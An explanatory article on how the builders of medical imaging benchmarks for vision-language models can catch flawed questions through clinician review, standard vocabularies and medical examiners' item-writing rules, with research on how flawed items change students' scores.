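# Quality control for medical imaging benchmark questions: clinician review, standard vocabularies and examination standards

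## What a medical imaging test question is and how it can fail

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well these models read medical images. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound pictures or microscope slides, each with a stored answer. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. That score means little if the questions are ambiguous, the stored answers are wrong, or a model can answer without the image. Benchmark builders have three main ways to guard against these faults: clinician review, mapping medical terms to standard vocabularies, and applying the rules and statistics that medical examiners use for their own tests.

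Few builders of question sets write every question by hand. Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows*, compared eleven radiology question sets from 2018 to 2023. Clinicians wrote the questions for three of them. For six, software generated questions from image captions and similar text, and clinicians checked the results. Software alone produced the other two. Automatic generation allows much larger sets. RadVisDial, for example, has a handmade version with 500 questions on 100 images and an automatic version with 455,300 questions on 91,060 images. But it also introduces noise, which Mishra and colleagues think makes automatic sets too inaccurate for clinical settings.

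### The parts of an item

Examiners call a single test question an item, and the word covers everything that scoring requires: the image, the question text, the options and the answer. Take an item built on a frontal chest radiograph, the ordinary chest X-ray:

> The image is a frontal chest radiograph of an adult. Which abnormality is present?
>
> A. Pleural effusion
>
> B. Pneumothorax
>
> C. Consolidation
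>
> D. Cardiomegaly

The stem is everything before the options, and the lead-in is the question that ends the stem. Option B is the key, the option scored as correct. The other three are distractors, meant to attract test-takers who do not know the answer. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and a pleural effusion is fluid in that space. Consolidation means fluid or other material has filled the lung's air spaces, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

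The answer key comes from the reference standard, which the test-taker never sees. This is the source of the answer that the builder treats as true. It might be a panel of radiologists who read the image, a CT scan of the same patient, or a label that software extracted from the radiologist's written report.

### Six faults in one item

**A question can inherit a wrong label from its source data.** Most of the large public collections of chest radiographs carry labels that software extracted from radiology reports, which routinely list what the radiologist did not find. If the software misses the "no" in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the image is labelled as a case of pneumothorax, and the benchmark builder uses that label as the answer key. A model that recognises the chest as normal then has no correct option to choose.

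Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two board-certified radiologists to check such labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two widely used collections from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford. The check included 20 images with a pneumothorax label from each collection. One radiologist accepted the label on 30% of them in MIMIC-CXR and 20% in CheXpert; the other accepted 40% in both. These figures can't be treated as error rates because the samples are tiny, a pneumothorax can be hard to see on a frontal film, and the two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of all the images they checked. Even so, faulty extraction from the written reports appears to be a major cause of the rejected labels. Across all six categories in the check, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and on 64 of these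 the report supported the radiologist.

A question can have two defensible answers even when its labelled answer is correct. If the options include both pneumothorax and pleural fluid, for example, a patient with both conditions makes both options true. Radiologists may also differ on how far to interpret beyond what is visible. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 chest radiographs without the patients' histories, and separately label the matching reports. The senior radiologist who reviewed the conflicting labels traced many of the conflicts to the missing history. "Lung opacity" is a broad term for increased density and "consolidation" is a more specific one, and radiologists often use the history to choose between such terms. Without it, one reader may pick the broad term and another the specific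 one, so a competent radiologist could defend either answer to a question that offers both.

Builders can ask reviewers to flag ambiguous questions. For the question set described in *Aloe-Vision* (2026), the builders removed any question that at least two medical experts had marked as ambiguous, which was three of 108. That count is low because it excludes questions that only one expert marked.

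**Overlapping options.** Suppose option D were "tension pneumothorax", a pneumothorax in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, instead of cardiomegaly. Every tension pneumothorax is a pneumothorax, so an image of one would make both B and D true. A test-taker who assumes that exactly one option is true could also rule out D without the image, because if D were true, B would be true as well. Blind guessing would then succeed one time in three instead of one in four. *MedRCube* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,626 items, gives "Pneumonia" beside "Bacterial Pneumonia" as an example of the same fault. A reviewer can detect an overlap from the wording alone, but needs the image to detect a second finding.

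**Inconsistent terms.** Collections name the same finding differently. CheXpert uses the label "Pleural Effusion", while ChestX-ray14, another large American collection, uses "Effusion". The Spanish collection PadChest uses "Neumotórax" for pneumothorax. Rafferty and Rajan matched such labels under a radiologist's guidance and dropped some, such as "Infiltration", as too broad or ambiguous. A benchmark builder who pools sources without matching their labels may use "pneumothorax" in one question and "collapsed lung" in the next.

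The lead-in and the options can also belong to different categories. *MedBenchAgent* (2026), on automated benchmark construction, reports six faulty items in a sample of 1,000. In four of them, all about mammograms, the lead-in was about a BI-RADS category, which is a grade of suspicion, while the options were types of finding. All four had the same template-level mismatch, which software can copy into every item it generates from the template. Source labels can also mix categories in a subtler way. *CheXpert* (2019) includes pneumonia among its 14 labels but acknowledges that it is a clinical diagnosis. If pneumonia replaced consolidation in the pneumothorax item, the item would mix findings visible on the image with a diagnosis that a doctor bases partly on other evidence.

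**The text can give away the answer.** If the stem said that the patient was a tall, thin man of 22 with sudden chest pain on one side, many medical students would choose pneumothorax without seeing the image. The options can also reveal the answer, for example if B were "right-sided pneumothorax with partial collapse of the upper lobe" and the distractors were only one or two words long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, call such a cue a shortcut, meaning a signal that is irrelevant to what the item tests but lets a test-taker beat chance without using the image as intended. They add that clinical details are not faults in themselves, because age or sex may be necessary for the diagnosis. Someone therefore has to judge whether the details in each item are needed or act as a shortcut.

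Across six medical image question sets, Wang and colleagues found that open models averaged 62.6% with the full item, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. Most of the score is therefore attainable without the image. The gap of about nine points between the first two figures does not measure how often the models used the image, since a model may be able to answer the same item with or without it. An expert review reported in *MedLVR* (2026) also found questions answerable from text. These were among the most common failures, though 91.7% of the 1,200 generated examples passed all four of the review's criteria.

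**The image may not show the answer.** A small pneumothorax may appear on an X-ray only as a faint line near the top of the lung, so a patient may have one that a CT scan would confirm but the test image does not show. Shrinking the image makes this worse. Mishra and colleagues reviewed studies up to September 2024 and found that most of the models took images of 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which fine detail disappears. None of the models accepted more than one view, although the review cites American College of Radiology guidance that accurate diagnosis from X-rays needs at least two. Many later models accept larger images and several at once, but that does not help if the benchmark contains only one small frontal view per patient.

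### Reliability and validity

These faults can damage a score's reliability or its validity. Reliability is the degree to which the score would stay the same if the model took the test again, another panel set the answer keys, or the builder drew other items of the same kind. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, here the reading of medical images. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) takes the fuller term, construct validity, from psychological testing. Nobody can measure depression or clinical reasoning directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, so a tester has to infer them from answers. That inference can be wrong even when the answers never change.

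Questions that can be guessed from the text make a test less valid but can leave its reliability intact. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The study tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest findings, and one of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, said yes to every question it answered, whatever the radiograph showed. Its behaviour is perfectly repeatable but involves no image reading. In one block of 452 questions the finding was always present, so always answering yes would score 100%, and a language model that received no image scored 91.8%.

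A wrong label also damages validity first, because the key marks the same correct answer wrong on every run. Wrong keys also make models harder to compare. If a fraction *e* of four-option items have a wrong key, the true answer is still among the options, and a model's mistakes fall evenly on the other three, then a model with true accuracy *a* scores *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/3. With one key in ten wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.3%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 64.0%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 17.3, and more items are needed to detect it. Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones, because a model trained on labels from the same software that labelled the test can learn the software's mistakes and earn marks for them.

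Two defensible answers also reduce reliability, because a second panel might choose the other option as the key. If the image cannot settle the question, even a skilled reader has to guess, and the mark depends partly on luck and partly on knowing which findings are common. When options overlap, a reader may have to guess between two true answers, and anyone who notices the overlap can rule out an option by logic alone. Inconsistent terms mainly reduce validity, since part of the test becomes a test of vocabulary. They can also make results for a single finding less stable. If half of the pneumothorax items use another name, the score for "pneumothorax" is based on half as many items.

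Agreement on an answer key does not show that the key is valid. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two radiologists who labelled the written reports for consolidation reached 0.94, but the report labels agreed with labels read from the images at only about 0.22. A benchmark that took its answers from those reports would have highly repeatable keys, but a radiologist looking at the images alone would not have given many of those answers. Neither set of labels is automatically correct, because the reports draw on clinical history that the image labels lack. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the ranking of fine-tuned vision-language models under one set of labels was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other.

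Such rankings influence which models developers take further. Alaa and colleagues point out that medical scores carry more weight than ordinary image classification scores because they imply general clinical skill. Developers also reuse benchmark labels as rewards in training, so a wrong answer key trains the model towards the wrong answer.

### What each control could catch

In clinician review, doctors read each question and judge whether it is clear and its keyed answer is correct. Term mapping replaces each medical term with its entry in a controlled vocabulary, such as RadLex for radiology, ICD-11 for diseases or the Human Phenotype Ontology for the abnormalities that accompany disease. Examination standards are the rules that medical exam writers follow, together with statistics on how test-takers answered each question.

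| Fault | Main damage | Controls that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inherited label | Validity | Clinician review with the image; item statistics can flag suspects |
| Two defensible answers | Reliability and validity | Clinician review with the image; item statistics can flag suspects |
| Overlapping options | Reliability and validity | Writing rules; term mapping, if the vocabulary records which terms are kinds of others |
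| Inconsistent terms | Validity | Term mapping; writing rules, where lead-in and options do not match |
| Answer guessable from text | Validity | Writing rules; clinician review; a trial run without the image |
| Image cannot settle the question | Reliability and validity | Clinician review with the image |

Mapping terms to a standard vocabulary cannot show that a label is wrong. "Pneumothorax" maps to the same entry whether or not the patient has one, so a question with a wrong answer key can still have flawless terminology.

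Clinician review can catch the widest range of faults, but only if reviewers see the image and receive the right instructions. *PathOPEN* (2026), a set of questions on microscope slides, scores a correct option 0 for visual grounding if the question text or general medical knowledge is enough to identify it, and 2 if only examining the image can confirm it. Without such an instruction, a reviewer may approve a medically accurate question that can be answered without the image. In *MedRCube*, a language model reviewed every item but used only the text, so it could detect overlapping options such as "Pneumonia" and "Bacterial Pneumonia" but could not check the marked answer against the image. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the source labels may remain.

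The share of questions that reviewers check also matters. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025) is a chest X-ray set of roughly 17,500 question-answer pairs. Two radiologists reviewed 100 of them, or 0.57%, and after discussion rated all 100 acceptable. Even if those pairs were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 3%, or some 500 faulty pairs in the whole set. A review of that size can estimate how common faults are, but it leaves nearly all of them in place.

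## The rules medical examiners write questions by

Medical examiners dealt with most of these faults long before anyone tested an AI model. In the United States, the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards run the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and the American Board of Radiology (ABR) examines radiologists for specialty certification. NBME and ABR both publish rules for question writers. The sixth edition of the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the NBME rules, and NBME still distributes it as its current guide. The rules mostly come from the experience of staff who have reviewed questions with hundreds of committees. Few come with experimental evidence, so they show what careful examiners avoid but rarely how much each fault distorts a score.

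### One best answer on a single scale

NBME now uses only one-best-answer items, in which the test-taker picks the single most accurate option. The incorrect options, called distractors, need not be completely wrong. Billings and colleagues describe a 32-year-old man who has grown steadily weaker over four days, soon after a respiratory infection, and has lost his reflexes. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Poliomyelitis and myasthenia gravis are also possible, but less likely. The item is fair because all five diagnoses can be ranked from least to most likely, and experts agree on which is most likely.

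An item fails this requirement when its options answer different questions. Suppose the lead-in for a chest radiograph were "Which of the following is true of this image?" and the options were "The heart is enlarged", "The patient is rotated" and "CT is the best next step". All three might be true, and nobody could rank them from most to least correct.

This lead-in also fails the cover test, in which a writer hides the options and checks whether a knowledgeable person could still answer. "Which abnormality is present?" passes if the radiograph shows one clear pneumothorax. If it shows a pneumothorax and an effusion, the reader can't tell which one the writer wants. The test can expose a second defensible answer only if the person applying it sees the image.

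NBME has retired the other main format, in which test-takers mark every true option. That format requires each option to be absolutely true or false. Reviewers often changed the answer key for these items, and rewrote or discarded them far more often than items in other formats. Yes-or-no benchmark questions, such as those Lotfinia and colleagues used, have the same weakness. "Is there cardiomegaly?" has no clear answer when the heart is borderline in size, so the reader has to guess what cutoff the builder used. In a one-best-answer item, cardiomegaly could still be a fair keyed answer if the other options were clearly less likely.

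### The five basic rules

Billings and colleagues give five rules for writing a one-best-answer item:

1. Focus on one important concept.
2. Test the application of knowledge, not the recall of an isolated fact.
3. Make the lead-in a focused, closed and clear question that the test-taker can answer from the stem alone.
4. Make all the options plausible and of the same kind.
5. Review the item and remove technical flaws.

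To test whether students can apply knowledge, writers usually open with a vignette, a short account of a patient. In one NBME example, 90% of the weakest fifth of students answered correctly when asked outright which kidney abnormality is most likely in children with nephrotic syndrome, a condition in which the kidneys leak protein. That fell to 82% when the question instead described a swollen two-year-old with laboratory results, and to 66% with a longer description. The strongest fifth stayed at 98% or 99% throughout. The added detail made the question harder almost only for students who knew less, which is what an examiner wants. This is a single example without an image, though, and other vignettes may not work as well.

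Details about a patient can also make an item too easy. Billings and colleagues ask writers to consider whether the clinical reasoning requires a characteristic such as ancestry and whether including it gives the answer away. If a man with anaemia and small, pale red blood cells comes from Greece, his origin gives away the diagnosis of thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder common around the Mediterranean. Tay-Sachs disease, also inherited, is so rare that a question about an infant with it could be unreasonably hard if the writer left out the family's ancestry. By the same reasoning, a writer who wants to test image reading would delete "tall, thin" from the stem of a pneumothorax item.

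### Two families of flaws

The fifth rule concerns two kinds of technical flaws. The first, irrelevant difficulty, causes people who know the subject to get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to the subject.

| Flaw | Imaging example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long or complex options | Every option begins "The radiograph shows an abnormality most consistent with" | Move the shared words to the stem |
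| Complicated stem | "Rank nodules I to V by suspicion", with options such as "III, I, V, II, IV" | Ask which nodule is most suspicious |
| Inconsistent numbers | "Under 6 mm", "6 to 8 mm", "over 8 mm", "12 mm" | Use one format, without overlaps |
| Vague terms | "Often occurs in smokers" | Remove the frequency word |
| "None of the above" | The last option for a normal radiograph | Write "Normal chest radiograph" |
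| Nonparallel options | "Pneumothorax", "The heart is enlarged", "Needs a CT scan" | Give all options the same form |
| Negative lead-in | "All of these findings are present EXCEPT" | Ask which finding is present |

Even experts disagree about what vague terms mean. Collins's guide for radiologists, *Writing Multiple Choice Questions for Continuing Medical Education Activities and Self-Assessment Modules*, describes an NBME study of 60 people who wrote questions for specialty examinations. On average they took "frequently" to mean 70% of the time, but individual answers ranged from 20% to 80% and overlapped with the answers for "rarely".

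"None of the above" matters in imaging questions because many scans are normal. The option makes the test-taker weigh each listed finding against everything the writer left out, including faint abnormalities the writer may not have noticed. A specific option such as "Normal chest radiograph" commits both writer and test-taker to a definite reading.

Flaws of the second family help the testwise, people who are good at taking tests and can find the key without knowing the subject.

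| Flaw | Imaging example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical cue | "The image shows an", followed by "effusion", "pneumothorax" and "consolidation" | Ask a complete question |
| Options that cover every possibility | "Since the last scan the nodule has": "grown", "shrunk", "stayed the same size", "caused pain" | Replace at least one of the first three |
| Absolute terms | "Benign nodules never grow" | Remove "always" and "never" |
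| Key that stands out | "Community-acquired streptococcal pneumonia" beside "Tuberculosis" and "Blastomycosis" | Shorten it to "Streptococcal pneumonia" |
| Repeated word | The stem mentions pleuritic pain, and only the key contains "pleural" | Remove the word or use it in every option |
| Convergence | "Left effusion", "right effusion", "left pneumothorax", "left consolidation" | Balance the terms |

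The example of a key that stands out comes from Collins. Convergence, the hardest of these flaws to notice, arises when a writer makes distractors by changing one part of the key at a time. In the last row, "left" occurs three times and "effusion" twice, so a guesser can arrive at "left effusion" by counting words. Software that builds distractors by altering the correct label could easily produce the same pattern.

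Researchers have also measured how such flaws change students' scores and pass rates. The guides themselves mostly argue from examples.

### What the radiology guides add

ABR's *Item Writers' Guide* (2018) contains many of the same rules, including the cover test, and is stricter on several points. Each item must set one task. Its example is a mammography item that asks for both the BI-RADS category and the next step, with options such as "Category 4: Suspicious; biopsy". The board splits this into two items because it gives no partial credit and because parts repeated across the options are clues to the answer.

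Writers must also supply at least one complete reference that supports the correct answer. They must avoid controversial material, which for ABR includes regional practices, the methods of particular doctors and topics that may soon change. Distractors must be real entities, so writers may not invent diagnoses. ABR allows three to five options per item, whereas NBME's standard format has at least four. ABR prefers a few plausible distractors to a longer list padded with obviously wrong ones. It bans "all of the above" because a candidate who recognises two correct options can infer the rest. It also bans "none of the above", although it acknowledges that this option can make candidates study the list more carefully.

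Distractors affect how hard a question is, which the ABR illustrates with a question about the capital of Arizona. If the options are Phoenix, Albuquerque, Dallas and Sacramento, the reader only has to know which city is in Arizona, but if they are Phoenix, Tucson, Flagstaff and Yuma, the reader has to know the capital. A benchmark builder who draws distractors at random from a list of labels will often produce the easier kind of question, such as one about a chest radiograph with "hip fracture" among the options.

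One of ABR's own corrections shows that an item can follow the rules about form and still have a wrong key. The original item asks for a characteristic of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, and the key is "It may involve the epiphysis" (the end of a long bone). ABR objects that "may" gives the key away, since almost anything may happen. Its revised version asks which part of the bone the tumour usually involves, and the key is still the epiphysis. But Ewing sarcoma usually arises in or near the shaft and seldom involves the epiphysis.

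Advice for radiologists on writing multiple-choice questions goes back at least to 1986, when Vydareny, Blane and Calhoun published *Guidelines for Writing Multiple-Choice Questions in Radiology Courses*. Collins combined their work with an early edition of the NBME manual in *Education techniques for lifelong learning* (RadioGraphics, 2006). The article cites their threshold below which a question separates strong and weak students too poorly to keep without revision. Radiologists needed such a guide because ABR had begun to require self-assessment modules with multiple-choice questions, and few radiologists had training in writing such questions.

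Collins suggests building distractors from real mistakes, by asking what people usually confuse a condition with. Collins also advises writers to vary the position of the correct answer, because they overuse B and C, and to check that no item gives away the answer to another. The web page *Test Writing Guidelines*, from an academic radiology association, now refers question writers to the NBME guide, the ABR guide and Collins. The three agree on most points, but they aren't independent, since Collins drew on NBME's work and both Collins and ABR used the writings of the testing specialist Thomas Haladyna.

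### Images and other media

Billings and colleagues recommend images that reproduce what a doctor would see in practice. They also advise never describing in words what the image can show, which removes cues from the text. In one of their items, the original stem describes a growth on a woman's hand as raised and well demarcated, with a centre of dead tissue. The improved version replaces that description with a photograph, so the student has to recognise these features.

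They also want each image to be free of distractions, and they list twelve in a single frame of video, including a wall socket and a bearded man in the background. Such details slow test-takers down and make the item easy to remember and pass on. Writing several items for each image reduces that risk. On a radiograph, an arrow, a hospital's own marker or a chest drain could be similarly distracting. A drain is an especially strong cue to a pneumothorax, because doctors insert one to treat it.

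The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) is more demanding in *A Brief Guide to Writing Good Multiple Choice Questions*, which requires test images to be technically superb, classic examples with readily apparent findings and rules out "eye tests". ABR also has a format in which candidates must point to the finding. For example, they may have to drag a label onto a fracture, into an area the question writer has marked, so they can't answer by choosing the most likely word from a list.

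### From blueprint to retirement

Writing items is only one stage of developing an examination. The main reference work for American test developers is *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), by AERA, APA and NCME, three professional associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement. It is being revised, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names Ye Tong of NBME as a co-chair of the committee. The *Credentialing checklist*, a tool for evaluating professional examinations, quotes four phases of test development from the 1999 edition. Developers first define the test's purpose and scope, then write its specifications, then develop, field-test and select items, and finally assemble and evaluate the test.

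The specifications are a blueprint that fixes how many items each topic and each task will get. In an example from Billings and colleagues, a test on the heart has ten items on ischaemic heart disease, six on hypertension, four on systolic heart failure and two on diastolic heart failure. A second dimension divides the items by task, such as diagnosis or prognosis. A blueprint for a chest X-ray benchmark could likewise set the number of pneumothorax items. Without a blueprint, the mix of items depends on what the source collection contains.

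*Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) gives the fullest account of how items are then written and reviewed. The committee in charge of each examination continually assessed its pool of items, and new items were assigned for topics that had too few. Members of separate writing committees, who had attended a workshop on item writing, each wrote about 50 items a year. An editor checked every draft for flaws, and the author approved the changes and verified the answer key. At a three-day meeting, authors read their items aloud and the writing committee accepted, rewrote or deleted each one. It typically accepted 90% or more.

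Accepted items then went into real examinations unscored, and candidates could not tell which ones they were. At least 200 people answered each item. To advance, an item generally needed 30% to 97% of candidates to answer it correctly, and candidates who did well overall had to be more likely to get it right. A review committee then considered the item's text and statistics together and could approve it, send it back for another trial or for rewriting, or delete it. Approved items were reviewed again after three years.

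The current process has the same outline. *What Goes into Making an NBME Assessment* (NBME, 2026) describes a blueprint, more than 400 volunteer experts, committee review and unscored use of questions before they count toward scores. *Journey of an Item* (NBME, 2026) adds periodic review until a question is retired. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), at least two interdisciplinary committees review each question.

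ABR runs its main statistical check later, after the examination. *The Life Cycle of an ABR Exam Question* (Podgorsak, Covey and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that yields about 5,000 new items a year. A volunteer drafts an item with images and a reference, staff check the images for quality and patient information, and a committee debates the wording by video. After the examination, but before candidates receive results, statisticians look for signs of a flawed item, such as two reasonably correct answers. They and the subject experts can then remove the item from scoring. ABR also reuses items that have worked well, which keeps difficulty steadier from year to year. *The Process of Creating ABR Examinations* (ABR, 2017) put the mix at about 60% new and 40% reused items.

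Examiners also have to set a pass mark. For the USMLE, independent panels estimate how likely a minimally proficient candidate is to answer each question correctly, then revise their estimates after seeing how real candidates did. A committee considers the result alongside other evidence and sets the pass mark, typically about 60% correct answers. *Volunteers Play Crucial Role in Creating Relevant and Appropriate Exams* describes a similar method, the Angoff process, for the ABR's examinations. Imaging benchmarks seldom have a pass mark, so a score of 60% allows comparison with other models but does not show whether a model is competent.

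### What benchmark builders have to change

Some of these rules suit benchmarks as they stand. Bao and colleagues, for example, adapted examination rules into a checklist for MedRCube. Other rules were written for human candidates taking a confidential test.

Billings and colleagues warn writers not to follow real cases too closely, because real patients often have atypical features that confuse test-takers, especially beginners. They allow some atypical features in specialty examinations. RSNA goes further and demands classic images. A benchmark builder may instead want atypical images, since a model used in a hospital will have to handle faint findings, poor positioning and patients with several diseases. A model that does well on classic images could still fail on these. But difficult images also leave more room for a second defensible answer, so a builder who includes them needs stronger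 evidence for the answer key, such as a CT scan of the same patient. Reporting classic and atypical cases separately would keep a low score on atypical cases from being mistaken for poor performance on basic ones.

NBME's advice on balancing text and image also needs changing for benchmarks of image reading. Billings and colleagues want items that test-takers can't answer from the image alone, because they aim to test clinical reasoning. In a benchmark of image reading, an item that can be answered from the image alone may be ideal, and being answerable from the text alone is the more serious fault.

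ABR's reference rule covers only part of what an imaging item needs. A textbook can confirm a general fact, such as that cancer is the most common cause of a blocked superior vena cava (the large vein that returns blood from the upper body), but not that a particular radiograph shows a pneumothorax. To support a finding on a specific image, the builder has to document the reference standard: who read the image, what else they knew, and whether another test confirmed the finding.

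The number of questions is another difficulty. Collins notes that professional writers allow an hour or more for one good item. At that rate, MedRCube's 7,626 items would take one person about four years of full-time work. ABR spent more than $100,000 on one year's questions for an examination, even with the help of volunteers. Benchmark builders who generate thousands of items automatically can use software to enforce a blueprint and many rules of form, but they can't give every item the committee debate that examiners rely on.

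Examiners also keep their questions secret. USMLE treats its materials as confidential, and from 2028 it will offer its three examinations on only 45 days a year in total, partly to strengthen security, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026). A public benchmark reuses the same questions, and these and their answers can end up in the training data of later models. Billings and colleagues advise examiners to watch for sudden changes in how many people answer a question correctly, since one cause is that test-takers have seen it before. On a public benchmark, a sudden rise in correct answers could equally mean that models have improved.

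Most benchmarks also have no unscored trial, so the first models to answer the items receive scores that count. If someone later finds a wrong key, papers may already have reported results that depend on it. A builder could try the items on existing models first, but these are a poor substitute for a large group of candidates. The margin of error on the share who answer an item correctly is at most about 7 percentage points either way with 200 test-takers, but it can reach about 35 points with eight models. That is the margin even if the models make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they share training data. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) gives the 1999 wording on unscored trials, that the sample should be as representative as possible of the people the test is for. For a benchmark, that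 population includes models that nobody has built yet. A trial on radiologists avoids this problem and can reveal ambiguous wording or a wrong key, but it can't show which cues a model would exploit.

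## Studies of students answering flawed questions

Researchers have used medical, nursing and veterinary schools' records of how students answered each examination question to check whether students answer differently when a question breaks the writing rules. Flaws are common. They lowered scores in some examinations, raised them in others and often made no measurable difference.

### Two studies with opposite results

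Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, randomly selected four examinations from basic science courses at an American medical school. Three raters, who did not know how students had performed, checked all 219 items against 31 writing rules. They classed the 100 items that broke at least one rule as flawed. Downing then scored every student twice on each test, once on the flawed items and once on the others. Teachers had set a pass mark for each item in advance, so each score had its own pass mark.

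| Test | Flawed items | Average score, unflawed items | Average score, flawed items | Pass rate, unflawed items | Pass rate, flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 72 (38%) | 75% | 71% | 94% | 89% |
| B | 26 of 40 (65%) | 81% | 74% | 94% | 92% |
| C | 28 of 54 (52%) | 73% | 58% | 85% | 50% |
| D | 19 of 53 (36%) | 69% | 69% | 72% | 73% |

The flawed items were 0 to 15 percentage points harder. Across the four tests, students passed 646 times out of 749 (86%) on the unflawed items and 574 times (77%) on the flawed ones. The 53% and 47% in the paper's abstract are shares of all the passes, not pass rates.

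In 102 cases a student passed on the unflawed items and failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened. Downing concluded that flaws alone may have wrongly failed as many as 10% to 15% of the students tested. That estimate is probably too high, because any two short tests will disagree about some students by chance, and Test C accounts for 62 of the net loss of 72 passes. Nobody had written flawed and unflawed versions of the same question, so the flawed items in Test C may have covered harder topics. The teachers had not expected a difference, though, since their pass marks for the two sets were almost identical (59% and 58%).

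Flaws had little effect on reliability. A confusing format may trip up the same students every time, so the damage is to validity instead.

Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, found the opposite result for pass rates. They studied ten papers from a nursing programme in Hong Kong, where a panel of four judged 47.3% of the items to be flawed. When they rescored the papers without those items, the number of students who passed fell from 779 (94.3%) to 748 (90.6%), but the share who scored 80% or more rose from 14.5% to 20.9%. They concluded that the flaws had helped borderline students and penalised strong ones, who may rely more on knowledge than on test-taking skill.

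Some of that pattern could come from shortening the test. Removing nearly half the items makes percentage scores noisier, so more students would fall below the 50% pass mark and more would rise above 80% even if the flaws had no effect. Item discrimination, the correlation between success on one item and the score on the whole test, is better evidence for their explanation. Tarrant and Ware found that the flawed items were about as hard as the others on average but discriminated less well between strong and weak students.

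### Why flaws can raise or lower scores

The two studies involved different kinds of flaw. Of Downing's 100 flawed items, 67 had an unfocused or negative stem, which tends to confuse people who know the answer. The raters recorded no keys that stood out by length, grammar or repeated words. The nursing papers came from a larger collection of 2,770 questions, which Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006) described in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*. A third of all flaws in that collection were implausible distractors, overlong keys, logical cues or words repeated in the key, each of which can help a student who does not know the answer.

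Suppose 60 of 100 students know the answer to a four-option item and the other 40 guess. On average, ten guessers will be right, so 70 students answer correctly. If the correct option is conspicuously long and half the guessers notice, those 20 choose it and five of the other 20 guess correctly, which raises the total to 85. If instead the stem is confusing and 15 of the students who know the answer misread it and choose a distractor, the total falls to 55. A test with equal numbers of both flaws would average 70, the same as a test with none, even though both flaws narrow the score gap between students who know the answer and students who don't.

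This would explain why studies that group all flaws together often find no effect on difficulty. Shultz, Kopale and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Examination Items*, analyzed flaws in the options separately from flaws in the stem for 928 pharmacy items, 80% of which had a flaw. Items with flawed options were easier than unflawed items, while items with flawed stems were as hard as unflawed ones.

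*The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026) found less support for the idea in 653 retired USMLE questions. Software flagged at least one flaw in 35% of them, mostly cues to the correct answer, although the question writers had followed guidelines against such cues. Students took about 14% longer on questions with confusing flaws, but only 30 questions had one. Questions with cues were no quicker to answer, and neither kind of flaw was directly associated with difficulty. The software detects patterns such as a repeated word, which may not always help a student find the correct answer.

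### Matched pairs of items

Researchers can separate a flaw's effect from the topic's by writing the same question with and without the flaw. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) did this in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*. They wrote 100 pairs of questions, ten for each of ten flaws, and used them in a mock examination for 263 medical students in Adelaide. One group saw the flawed versions of the questions for the first five flaws and the clean versions of the rest. The second group saw the reverse. They dropped two pairs because of copying errors.

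| Flaw | Predicted effect on scores | Change in share correct (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea in the options, not the stem | Lower | −13.1 | Yes |
| Two options that form an obvious pair | Higher | −3.6 | No |
| Stem without clear direction | Lower | −2.8 | No |
| "None of the above" or "all of the above" | Lower | −2.3 | No |
| Options out of order | None | −1.5 | No |
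| Unnecessary words | Lower | +3.9 | No |
| Key is the longest option | Higher | +4.4 | Yes |
| Implausible distractors | Higher | +4.5 | Yes |
| Clue from an eponym, a term named after a person | Higher | +8.3 | Yes |
| Negative question | Lower | +10.4 | Yes |

Pham and colleagues count four of their ten predictions as confirmed. The count excludes their prediction about options in the wrong order, where they expected no effect and found none. They conclude that flaws have no predictable effect and that question writers should therefore avoid all of them.

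The negative questions were easier, contrary to the prediction. Pham and colleagues suggest that writers of such questions often make the one false statement too obvious. Unexpectedly, students did slightly worse on the flawed items with pairs of similar options. One item asked how best to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place. The key was the concentration of carbon dioxide in the breath, and the flawed version added the concentration of oxygen as a distractor. A testwise student might narrow the choice to those two options, but the similar distractor may mislead as many students as it helps.

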